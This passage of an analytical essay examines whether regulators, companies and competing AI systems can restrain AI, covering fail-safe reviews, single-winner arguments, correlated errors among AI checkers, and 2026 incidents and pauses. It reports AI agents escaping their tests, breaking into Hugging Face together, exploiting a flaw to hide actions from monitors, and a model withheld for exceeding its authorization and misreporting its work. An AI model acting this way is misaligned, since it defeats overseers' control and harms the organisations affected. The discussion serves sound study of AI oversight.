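A promise about the final decision leaves much open, so some experts want governments to examine the whole system. A nuclear fail-safe review is a periodic, independent check for ways that weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. The United States carried one out in the early 1990s. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for new reviews in every nuclear-armed country, because AI undermines the assumptions, usually safe in earlier reviews, that equipment behaves as its designers intended and that adequate tests exist.

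A review of this kind could find hidden dependence that a pledge misses, such as two warning systems that appear separate but use the same AI model. But governments would keep most of the findings secret, so rivals would learn little from them, and the next software update could make the review out of date.

Daryl Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) proposes regular reports on the use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, also wants the major powers to discuss automatic "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. These resemble the circuit breakers on stock exchanges, but no outside authority could install them or check that they work. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) acknowledges that international limits on AI would be hard to verify, and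 suggests that countries also restrict themselves.

Kimball urged Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to open talks on nuclear risks and AI at their summit in Washington in September 2026. In November, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) was still calling for agreements that would "turn a broad political principle into operational safeguards". The United States and China had apparently not yet expanded on the sentence they agreed to in 2024.

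Governments could also give their leaders more time. In *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026), the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto warns that AI could shorten the time leaders have to deliberate and calm a crisis. Kimball wants nuclear powers to give up plans that depend on firing back promptly, and India has long asked them to take missiles off high alert. If a missile took a day to prepare for launch, a false alarm like Petrov's would be over long before anyone could act on it. The nuclear powers that keep missiles ready fear that an enemy would strike during that day, or would secretly get its own missiles ready first.

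## Would many AI systems keep one another in check?

Nuclear-armed governments restrain one another through fear of each other's weapons, even though no higher authority governs them. Some people expect AI systems to restrain one another in a similar way. If many companies and countries own machines of roughly equal ability, a machine that tries to seize control will face others that can detect and resist it. This is half of the fourth premise, that other systems and institutions limit both the machine and its makers. For this to work, no system can get too far ahead, and the others must not share the faults of the one trying to seize control.

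### Bostrom's case for a single winner

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that an AI project with a large enough lead could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority in technology and other resources to dominate the world completely. It could then form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

A singleton is a broader idea than sole control. A democratic world government would be a singleton, and it could still have courts, elections and a free press. A machine would have sole control only if nobody inside or outside the singleton could overrule it. For a lead to end that way, several things have to happen:

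1. One project reaches some critical level of ability before the others.
2. Its AI then improves so fast that the others can't catch up in time.
3. Rivals can't copy, steal or buy what it has, and no government stops it.
4. Greater ability gives it the practical means to overpower everyone else, such as new weapons or control of their computers.
5. It uses those means to shut its rivals out.
6. The machine makes the decisions, and its builders can't overrule it.

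Bostrom's argument depends most on the speed of improvement. Rivals in past technological races were often only months or a few years apart. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the first American satellite went up four months after Sputnik. If an AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, a lead of a few months would be more than enough. If the change took decades, many projects would go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought either result was possible if the change took months or years.

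The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is an awkward case for the fifth condition, because the United States didn't use it to take over the world. Bostrom replies that governments hold back for reasons a machine may lack, such as scruples, internal disagreements and fear of losing what they have. It is also doubtful that the American advantage was decisive, since the United States had few bombs and the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe.

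### The case for many competitors

The economist Robin Hanson argued that a single winner was unlikely in a 2008 online debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of disaster from AI. Hanson expects ability to come from many small improvements, made by many firms that trade with and copy one another. He thinks a firm that tried to develop everything alone would fall behind. Yudkowsky answered that economic history contains no example of a mind that can redesign itself.

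Eric Drexler reached a conclusion similar to Hanson's through a different argument. In his scheme of Comprehensive AI Services, many bounded systems automate AI research piece by piece, so the gains don't all go to a single machine. He also argued that people could stop even very capable systems from colluding by giving them different training, information and tasks.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) questions whether intelligence brings much power. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob has more power because he belongs to a society that has accumulated knowledge and coordinates well. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. So a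 machine somewhat cleverer than any person would still be far less capable than a whole society.

Grace adds that a feedback loop need not be fast, since technology has been helping people improve technology all along. She also thinks the usual argument that AI will lead to disaster is too broad, because it would predict disaster from corporations too. They pursue goals that differ from ours, with abilities far beyond any individual's, and people mostly keep them under control. But a corporation is made of people who can refuse orders or talk to a journalist, and Grace acknowledges that this may be why corporations are easier to control than AI would be.

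Grace's point about Alice is a good answer to stories in which one clever machine outwits the world alone, but a much weaker answer to the case of a company that runs a million copies of its best model. Those copies can divide up the work and share what they learn, which is how she says societies get their power. She guesses that AI systems would be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing what humanity knows. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but sees no case for thinking disaster is overwhelmingly likely.

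### How far ahead the leaders are

The market so far looks more like Hanson's picture than Bostrom's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into a score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for 100 days. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the top place, and the median time there was about seven weeks.

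These figures overstate how often one company overtakes another. Some changes at the top were too small to be statistically significant, and companies often replaced their own models. Three of the six longest leads ended when a new OpenAI model passed an older one. By Epoch's scores, four OpenAI models in turn held the lead for about seven months in 2025, from the release of o3 in April until Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed OpenAI in November.

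The lead among AI models was still changing hands in late 2026. In October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 to Astra's 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead is worth about four months of progress. A week after Fable 5.2's release, models from three companies held the top three places on a separate index (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). Google's model had led that index until Fable 5.2 passed it (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*).

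No company leads at everything. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that when Astra took first place overall, it scored 164 on software engineering, while the older Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong argues that if the top model's lead over other models on the index really has shrunk from 26 to 6 per cent, this is no longer a winner-take-all market.

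Other developers follow at a distance of months. Many of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| Who trails whom | By how much | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models behind the best closed ones | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| The same, in cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Mantell and Stewart |
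| Chinese models behind American ones | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | From 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Open models that run on a home computer's graphics card behind the best of all | A year or less | 2025 | Epoch AI |

The real gaps may be larger. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that leading companies don't always release their best models. No public ranking would have included the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

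The market evidence also comes from AI systems that are not yet superhuman. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### What a lead of four months could be worth

A short lead is reassuring only while progress continues at something like its present pace. The leader's advantage in ability is roughly

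advantage = pace of progress × lead in time

At 14 points a year, a four-month lead amounts to about 5 points. Suppose the leader's AI becomes good enough at AI research to speed up progress tenfold. The rival gets the same speedup four months later, when its own AI reaches that level. By then the leader has gained about 47 points, which is nearly the difference between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2. The rival is still only four months behind, but trying to restrain the leader's AI would now be like using the best model of 2023 to restrain the best model of late 2026.

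The tenfold figure is invented, and the true one could be far lower, because researchers have to test their ideas on expensive computers, and an AI that thinks of experiments faster doesn't make the experiments run faster. If the speed-up were only twofold, the gap would grow to about 9 points, close to the average gap of 8 between closed and open models in early 2026. The leader's discoveries could also leak, or a government could intervene.

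There are early signs that AI can help develop better AI. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Claude Fable 5.2's score was higher than the recent trend predicted. Bogaart and colleagues think AI's contributions to research could accelerate progress, but caution that one score is just one data point. So the present market is decent evidence that no company will get far ahead under present conditions, but it provides little evidence about a period in which the pace of progress depends on who is ahead.

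### Checks that fail together

Even if no system gets far ahead, the others have to notice when one goes wrong. If three AI systems each inspected a proposed change to a power grid and each missed a tenth of dangerous faults, together they would miss only one in a thousand, provided their misses were independent.

But that figure rises if there are common-cause failures, for example because all three learned from the same mistaken textbook. Let *p* be the share of faults that each checker misses, and let *b* be the share of those misses that come from a cause common to all. With *n* checkers, the share of faults that gets past everyone is about

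bp + ((1 − b)p)ⁿ

If a tenth of the misses share a cause, then *b* is 0.1, and three checkers let through 0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.0107 of faults, or about one in 93. That is nearly eleven times as many as before.

| Number of checkers | Faults missed by all, if independent | Faults missed by all, if a tenth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
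| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |

Adding more checkers after the third is almost useless, because no number of them can catch the one fault in a hundred that fools them all. Halving *b*, the share of common causes, helps much more, since three checkers would then miss one fault in 171. But *b* could be far above a tenth if a superhuman machine were trying to deceive its checkers, because a trick that works on one might well work on the others.

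### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. The first covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The second covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. In that collection, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

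When one model checks another, a mistake is hardest to catch if both give the same wrong answer, because two different wrong answers at least show that something is wrong. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A buyer who chooses the best model from each of three suppliers may therefore get less variety than she expects.

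Some of the agreement is harmless, because a question can have one especially tempting wrong answer, and the official answer is sometimes wrong. In the second collection, when both models were wrong, they gave different answers 58 per cent of the time, so a second model is still worth consulting.

Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job, and used the ratings to simulate a labour market. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms had chosen applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent received none. Firms should agree to some extent, since some applicants are less suitable. But if one model wrongly rejects an applicant, the next firm's model may do the same.

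Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure that accounts for accuracy, because two very good models will agree often simply by being right. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would produce. Take two models that each get 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions right. If they were independent, they would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree 91 per cent of the time, κ is 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5 questions in a hundred instead of one, so the second model repeats 55 per cent of the first one's mistakes instead of 10 per cent.

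Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with other developers' models in the same band. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained only a little of this.

They also had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models, without access to the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them (average correlation 0.84), and the effect remained, though weaker, after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, marked a small model from the same family as 71 per cent correct and a rival from Meta as 67 per cent, although the small model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 41 per cent to the rival's 51.

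Both studies measured similarity with multiple-choice questions, on models that are now several generations old. Neither shows what would happen if one system secretly tried to do harm and another was watching for it. But they weaken Drexler's argument about collusion, which relies on people being able to make the systems different enough. Agents also broke into Hugging Face together despite OpenAI's attempt to isolate them, which is another reason to worry about collusion.

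Variety is easier to get by using different kinds of checks. A spending limit or a human accountant is less likely than another language model to share a language model's blind spots. Separate organisations also help, because they have different information and interests. Hugging Face, for example, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did.

### A balance that leaves people out

Many AI systems could keep one another in check and still leave people with little say. Between 1772 and 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria preserved a balance among themselves partly by dividing Poland between them. None of the three came to dominate the others, and Poland disappeared from the map for more than a century. Powerful AI systems could likewise settle their disputes in ways that harm people, who would be the weakest party. The prediction that nobody will hand sole control to a machine would then be correct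 but not very reassuring.

Hanson replies that law and property could protect people. Since 2009 he has argued that it matters more for future machines to share our laws than our values. Machines that trade with one another need secure property and enforceable contracts, and if they seized what people own, any one of them could be the next to lose its property. Pensioners keep their savings under similar arrangements, although younger workers could easily overpower them. People might even become much richer. If their share of the world's wealth fell to 1 per cent while the total grew a thousandfold, they would be ten times as rich as they are now.

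Grace gives this reply some support. She points out that a person's power depends heavily on what society allows them to do, and that people may choose not to let AI systems own property, vote or receive wages. The systems would then enrich their human owners and have no wealth of their own to turn into influence. But she thinks AI systems might still take power in the long run, and that if they are very persuasive, there is a constant risk that people will hand it to them willingly.

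People could also be rich without being in charge. A pensioner with a large portfolio can't veto what the companies in it do, and the argument about checks and balances was that people would have a veto.

Property law has often failed to protect the weaker side. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. Six years later the federal government forced most of the Cherokee out anyway. The settlers who took the land went on respecting one another's property, and few seem to have worried that they would be forced out next. Machines could likewise respect one another's property but not people's, unless people, or machines that still obeyed them, ran the courts and the police.

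## Can laws, regulators and companies restrain those who build AI?

For now, people run the courts, the police and the regulators, and defenders of the argument expect these institutions to restrain AI companies as they have restrained other dangerous industries. Pinker's main evidence for this half of the fourth premise is the history of accidents. In his 2019 essay, he notes that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent, and often by 99, since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He credits a culture of safety in which governments and engineers learned from accident statistics, and complains that people who predict an AI disaster write as if none of this had happened.

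### How accidents became rarer

On American roads, for example, about 24 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 1921, compared with about 1.3 in 2023. If people each drive half a million miles in a lifetime, the 1921 rate means one death for every eight of them, and the 2023 rate means one for every 150 or so.

Officials had to record road deaths before anyone could learn much from them. Since 1975 a federal database has recorded every fatal crash on US public roads, including details such as whether occupants wore seat belts. Investigators looked for recurring causes, such as steering columns that crushed drivers' chests. A 1966 law let the US government set safety standards for all new cars, and the first standards included seat belts and steering columns that protect even careless drivers by absorbing the force of a crash.

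Liability also gave companies a reason to spend money on safety. In 1911 American states began to make employers pay for injuries at work regardless of who was at fault, which made dangerous machines expensive to own.

This history supports Pinker's faith in institutions but not in designers. Car makers resisted many of the rules, and much of the pressure came from campaigners, courts and legislators. Progress was also slow. About four million Americans have died on the roads since the first cars appeared.

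Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they point to the new trading curbs that followed the 2010 flash crash and write that as dangerous uses of AI arise, "we can and must regulate them". They also mention credible concerns that existing regulation of high-risk AI could lead to "runaway bureaucracy".

### Learning from failures that people survive

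Each car crash left nearly everyone else alive to study it. Suppose that every serious AI failure has the same chance, *d*, of doing irreversible harm to everyone. The average number of failures that people survive before the disastrous one is then

(1 − d) / d

If *d* is one in a thousand, people can expect 999 warnings. If it is one in ten, they can expect nine, with a one-in-ten chance of getting none.

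For cars, *d* is zero, since no crash can kill everybody. For AI, it probably rises as companies build more capable systems and connect them to more things. People would then learn mostly while failures were mild, and might have few chances to learn once they became dangerous.

Small failures can also have different causes from large ones, so preventing the small ones may not prevent the large ones. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. BP had tracked injuries from accidents such as slips and falls, and its figures had been improving. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had wrongly taken this improvement as a sign that it was controlling the risk of explosions.

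The AI agents that escaped from their tests in 2026 were a more relevant warning. They went beyond what people had authorised, which is also how many of the worst scenarios begin, so a company that learns to prevent small escapes may reduce the risk of large ones. But the machine in *AI 2027* behaves well until it can win, so its makers would have no small failures to learn from. Pinker's record shows that societies are good at learning from repeated, visible accidents, but provides much less evidence about a danger that may come with few or misleading warnings.

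### The Boeing 737 MAX

Commercial aviation learns from accidents about as well as any industry, yet its checks failed to prevent two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people within five months. The software at fault met nearly every condition in the argument about AI: it had one narrow job, engineers tested it, a regulator certified the aircraft, and two trained pilots sat at the controls.

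Boeing had wanted to compete quickly with a new Airbus, so it put larger engines on an old design. In some manoeuvres these tended to push the nose up. To compensate, Boeing added a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

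During development, Boeing let MCAS move the tail about four times as far as the original design allowed. Some of the FAA's own certification officials didn't learn of the change. The agency had also delegated much of the certification work, including approval of the safety assessment that covered MCAS, to Boeing employees acting on its behalf.

That assessment relied on pilots to correct a malfunction, and Boeing assumed that they would react within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. Boeing still left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It also had a commercial reason to present the new aircraft as almost unchanged, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

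On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to the fault. In December its analysts estimated that, without a software fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's life of some 45 years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. The estimate averaged one crash every three years, so a wait of a few months may have seemed acceptable. On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

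China grounded the aircraft the next day, and most other countries soon followed. The United States, which had certified it, waited until 13 March. US airlines couldn't carry passengers on it again for 20 months. During that time, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compared both sensors and could no longer act repeatedly on the same false reading. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA.

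Aviation's checks eventually worked. Within days of the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, regulators grounded every plane of that model until they trusted the repair. But the FAA had the power to do this after the first crash and chose not to use it. It also had experienced engineers, a century of accident reports and the right to refuse a certificate before any passenger boarded. Few officials who oversee AI companies have comparable advantages.

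### What each check can compel

The table compares the main checks on developers of advanced AI as of December 2026. In most cases, only the company that developed a system can stop it.

| Check | Who inspects | Who can stop a system | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office | The European Commission, for models on the EU market | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
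| California's SB 53 | No routine inspector; companies publish their plans and report incidents | Nobody, under this law | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A new office in the state's financial regulator receives reports | Nobody, under this law | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | An outside auditor or evaluator that the company works with | The company | None |
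| Embedded outside evaluators | Experts whom the company lets in | The company | None |
| Company safety policies | The company's staff and board | The company | None |

The European Union has the strongest powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer (Article 91), evaluate the model if the documents aren't enough (Article 92), and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93). AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* gives the maximum fine for inadequate safeguards, which would be €1.2 billion for a company with €40 billion in annual sales. At California's maximum rate, a company would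 have to commit more than a thousand violations to owe that much.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or the 29th according to Mondaq. Some requests covered safety, outside testing and how companies monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

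ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in early November about the escapes from testing, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, so a regulator also needs its own way of finding them.

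It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers contest the law's reach. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the law restrains a test only after containment has failed. A new aircraft, by contrast, needs official permission even for its first test flight.

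Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports that the Commission could also treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks in internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research. The same sources expected formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, though the Commission said it had so far only sent requests for information. Proceedings could worsen relations with the United States, where Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

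In the United States, California and New York have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, protect employees who report dangers, and report serious incidents to the state. Developers usually have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. Illinois has also taken up the subject in SB 315. Disclosure laws help the public and the courts hold companies to their published plans, and could provide the accident statistics on which Pinker's culture of safety depends. But an attack like the one in July, which lasted less than a week, could be over before a report was due in California.

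The federal government has mostly relied on agreement. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine advanced models before release. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names the companies as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each of them promised four layers of protection:

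1. controls that monitor its models in training and in use, and stop them breaking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This is a sensible design, and if all six companies carried it out well, they would have more oversight than in July. But nobody can punish a company that fails to do so. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and specifies no common method of testing. The companies will meet to agree on standards, so they will help decide what counts as passing.

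The accord allows for its measures to become law later, as many voluntary safety standards have in other industries. A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027.

Embedded evaluators could give outsiders a much closer view of AI companies. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside experts work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal systems in an earlier pilot and found several new weaknesses. Agents could have used one of these, a serious fault that OpenAI's staff had missed, to hide hundreds of their actions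 from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the repairs. They had no power to make OpenAI fix the serious fault or to keep the system off until they had checked.

### Pauses and withheld models

The companies' own policies are the only checks that have stopped advanced AI training so far. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, sorts models by the harm they could do. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains the top level for cybersecurity, "Critical". A model can reach this level by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and building working attacks on them without human help. It can also reach it by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.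 At that level, the policy calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified strong enough safeguards.

In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might be at the Critical level. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, notes that OpenAI had never before paused development for safety reasons. The company said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, though the incident had made them more urgent.

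OpenAI also set a deadline for stopping a system that misbehaves. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying. If they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore keep going for about an hour after detection. That would have been a great improvement in July, when the agents were active for days, but it would be too slow for a fault like Knight Capital's, which nearly bankrupted the firm in 45 minutes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covers, so a company short of money might be tempted to cut back on monitoring.

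OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI added that the agents had found no easy way to do this while hiding from its monitors. It repaired the flaws, cut its training systems off from the internet, and resumed training on 1 October.

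Also in September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Withholding a nearly finished product is better evidence of restraint than a promise, because the company gives up sales.

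Anthropic has paused work too. In its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

But in February, Anthropic had rolled back its promise to stop training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its means of controlling them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The change came in an update to its safety policy. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the world may end up less safe, because the less careful ones will take the lead. A rule that binds every competitor would remove this problem, which is a good argument for a law. Company policies are harder to rely on because they are weakest when a rival is close behind, and in late 2026 the leading companies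 were only months apart.

A policy can also stay in place while its practical effect changes. OpenAI formally classed Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September. By late October it had released GPT-6.1 Terra, which also meets the Critical threshold, to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and education users. OpenAI's own examples of work for Terra include copying invoice details into accounting software. The policy allows such a release if the safeguards are good enough, and Terra keeps the protections built for Astra. But in less than three months, OpenAI went from pausing work on a model that might be Critical to selling one that meets the threshold cheaply for office work, and no outside authority had to agree that the safeguards were adequate.

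Defenders of the argument can fairly say that the checks worked. Within a few months of the first serious incident, companies noticed dangerous behaviour, stopped profitable work, spent heavily on repairs and kept a flawed model off the market. Comparable progress in road safety took decades. Nobody died in the July break-in, and people kept the ability to switch everything off. Pinker's critics had often predicted, wrongly, that competition would make any pause impossible.

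Critics can answer that the pauses were voluntary and came after the harm. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and none of them had agreed to take part in its tests. No regulator ordered the pauses, set the conditions for ending them or inspected the repairs before training resumed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that such decisions "may be reviewed" by an internal advisory group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. Outsiders can't easily tell whether those bodies do the job well.

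The pauses also set the companies back only slightly. OpenAI's two lasted a total of 25 days, about a fifth of a four-month lead over a rival, and neither stopped all of its work. No company has yet paused for long enough to lose its place to a competitor. A company willing to stop for two weeks might not stop for a year, which a really dangerous model might require. OpenAI and Anthropic also have investors to satisfy. In November, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time.

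The critics are more convincing about what would happen in a harder case. The 2026 record is good evidence that companies will stop when the danger is obvious and they can afford to stop. If either condition failed, a regulator would need the power to order a halt. Among the checks in the table, only the EU's gives a regulator that power, and only for models on the EU market.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

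All of these checks restrain companies, but governments will also use powerful AI. In 2026, Anthropic tried to limit how the US military could use its model, Claude.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its account of the dispute from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept similar wording. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a significant risk to the Pentagon's supply chain, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

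Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judge found that one designation had no basis in the law Hegseth relied on and was an unconstitutional attempt to punish Anthropic for speaking out about AI policy. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

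The courts disagreed less than these results suggest. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system, while the law in the Washington case covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The Washington majority therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. The dissenting judge thought the second law required malice too, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

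The majority's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer some questions from researchers at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version once it was in use, but the court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

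The Pentagon has a reasonable point about who should be in charge. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a war, but nobody elected Anthropic. Few people would want a private company to be able to stop a military operation by changing its software or its terms. Limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance would be more legitimate if Congress wrote them.

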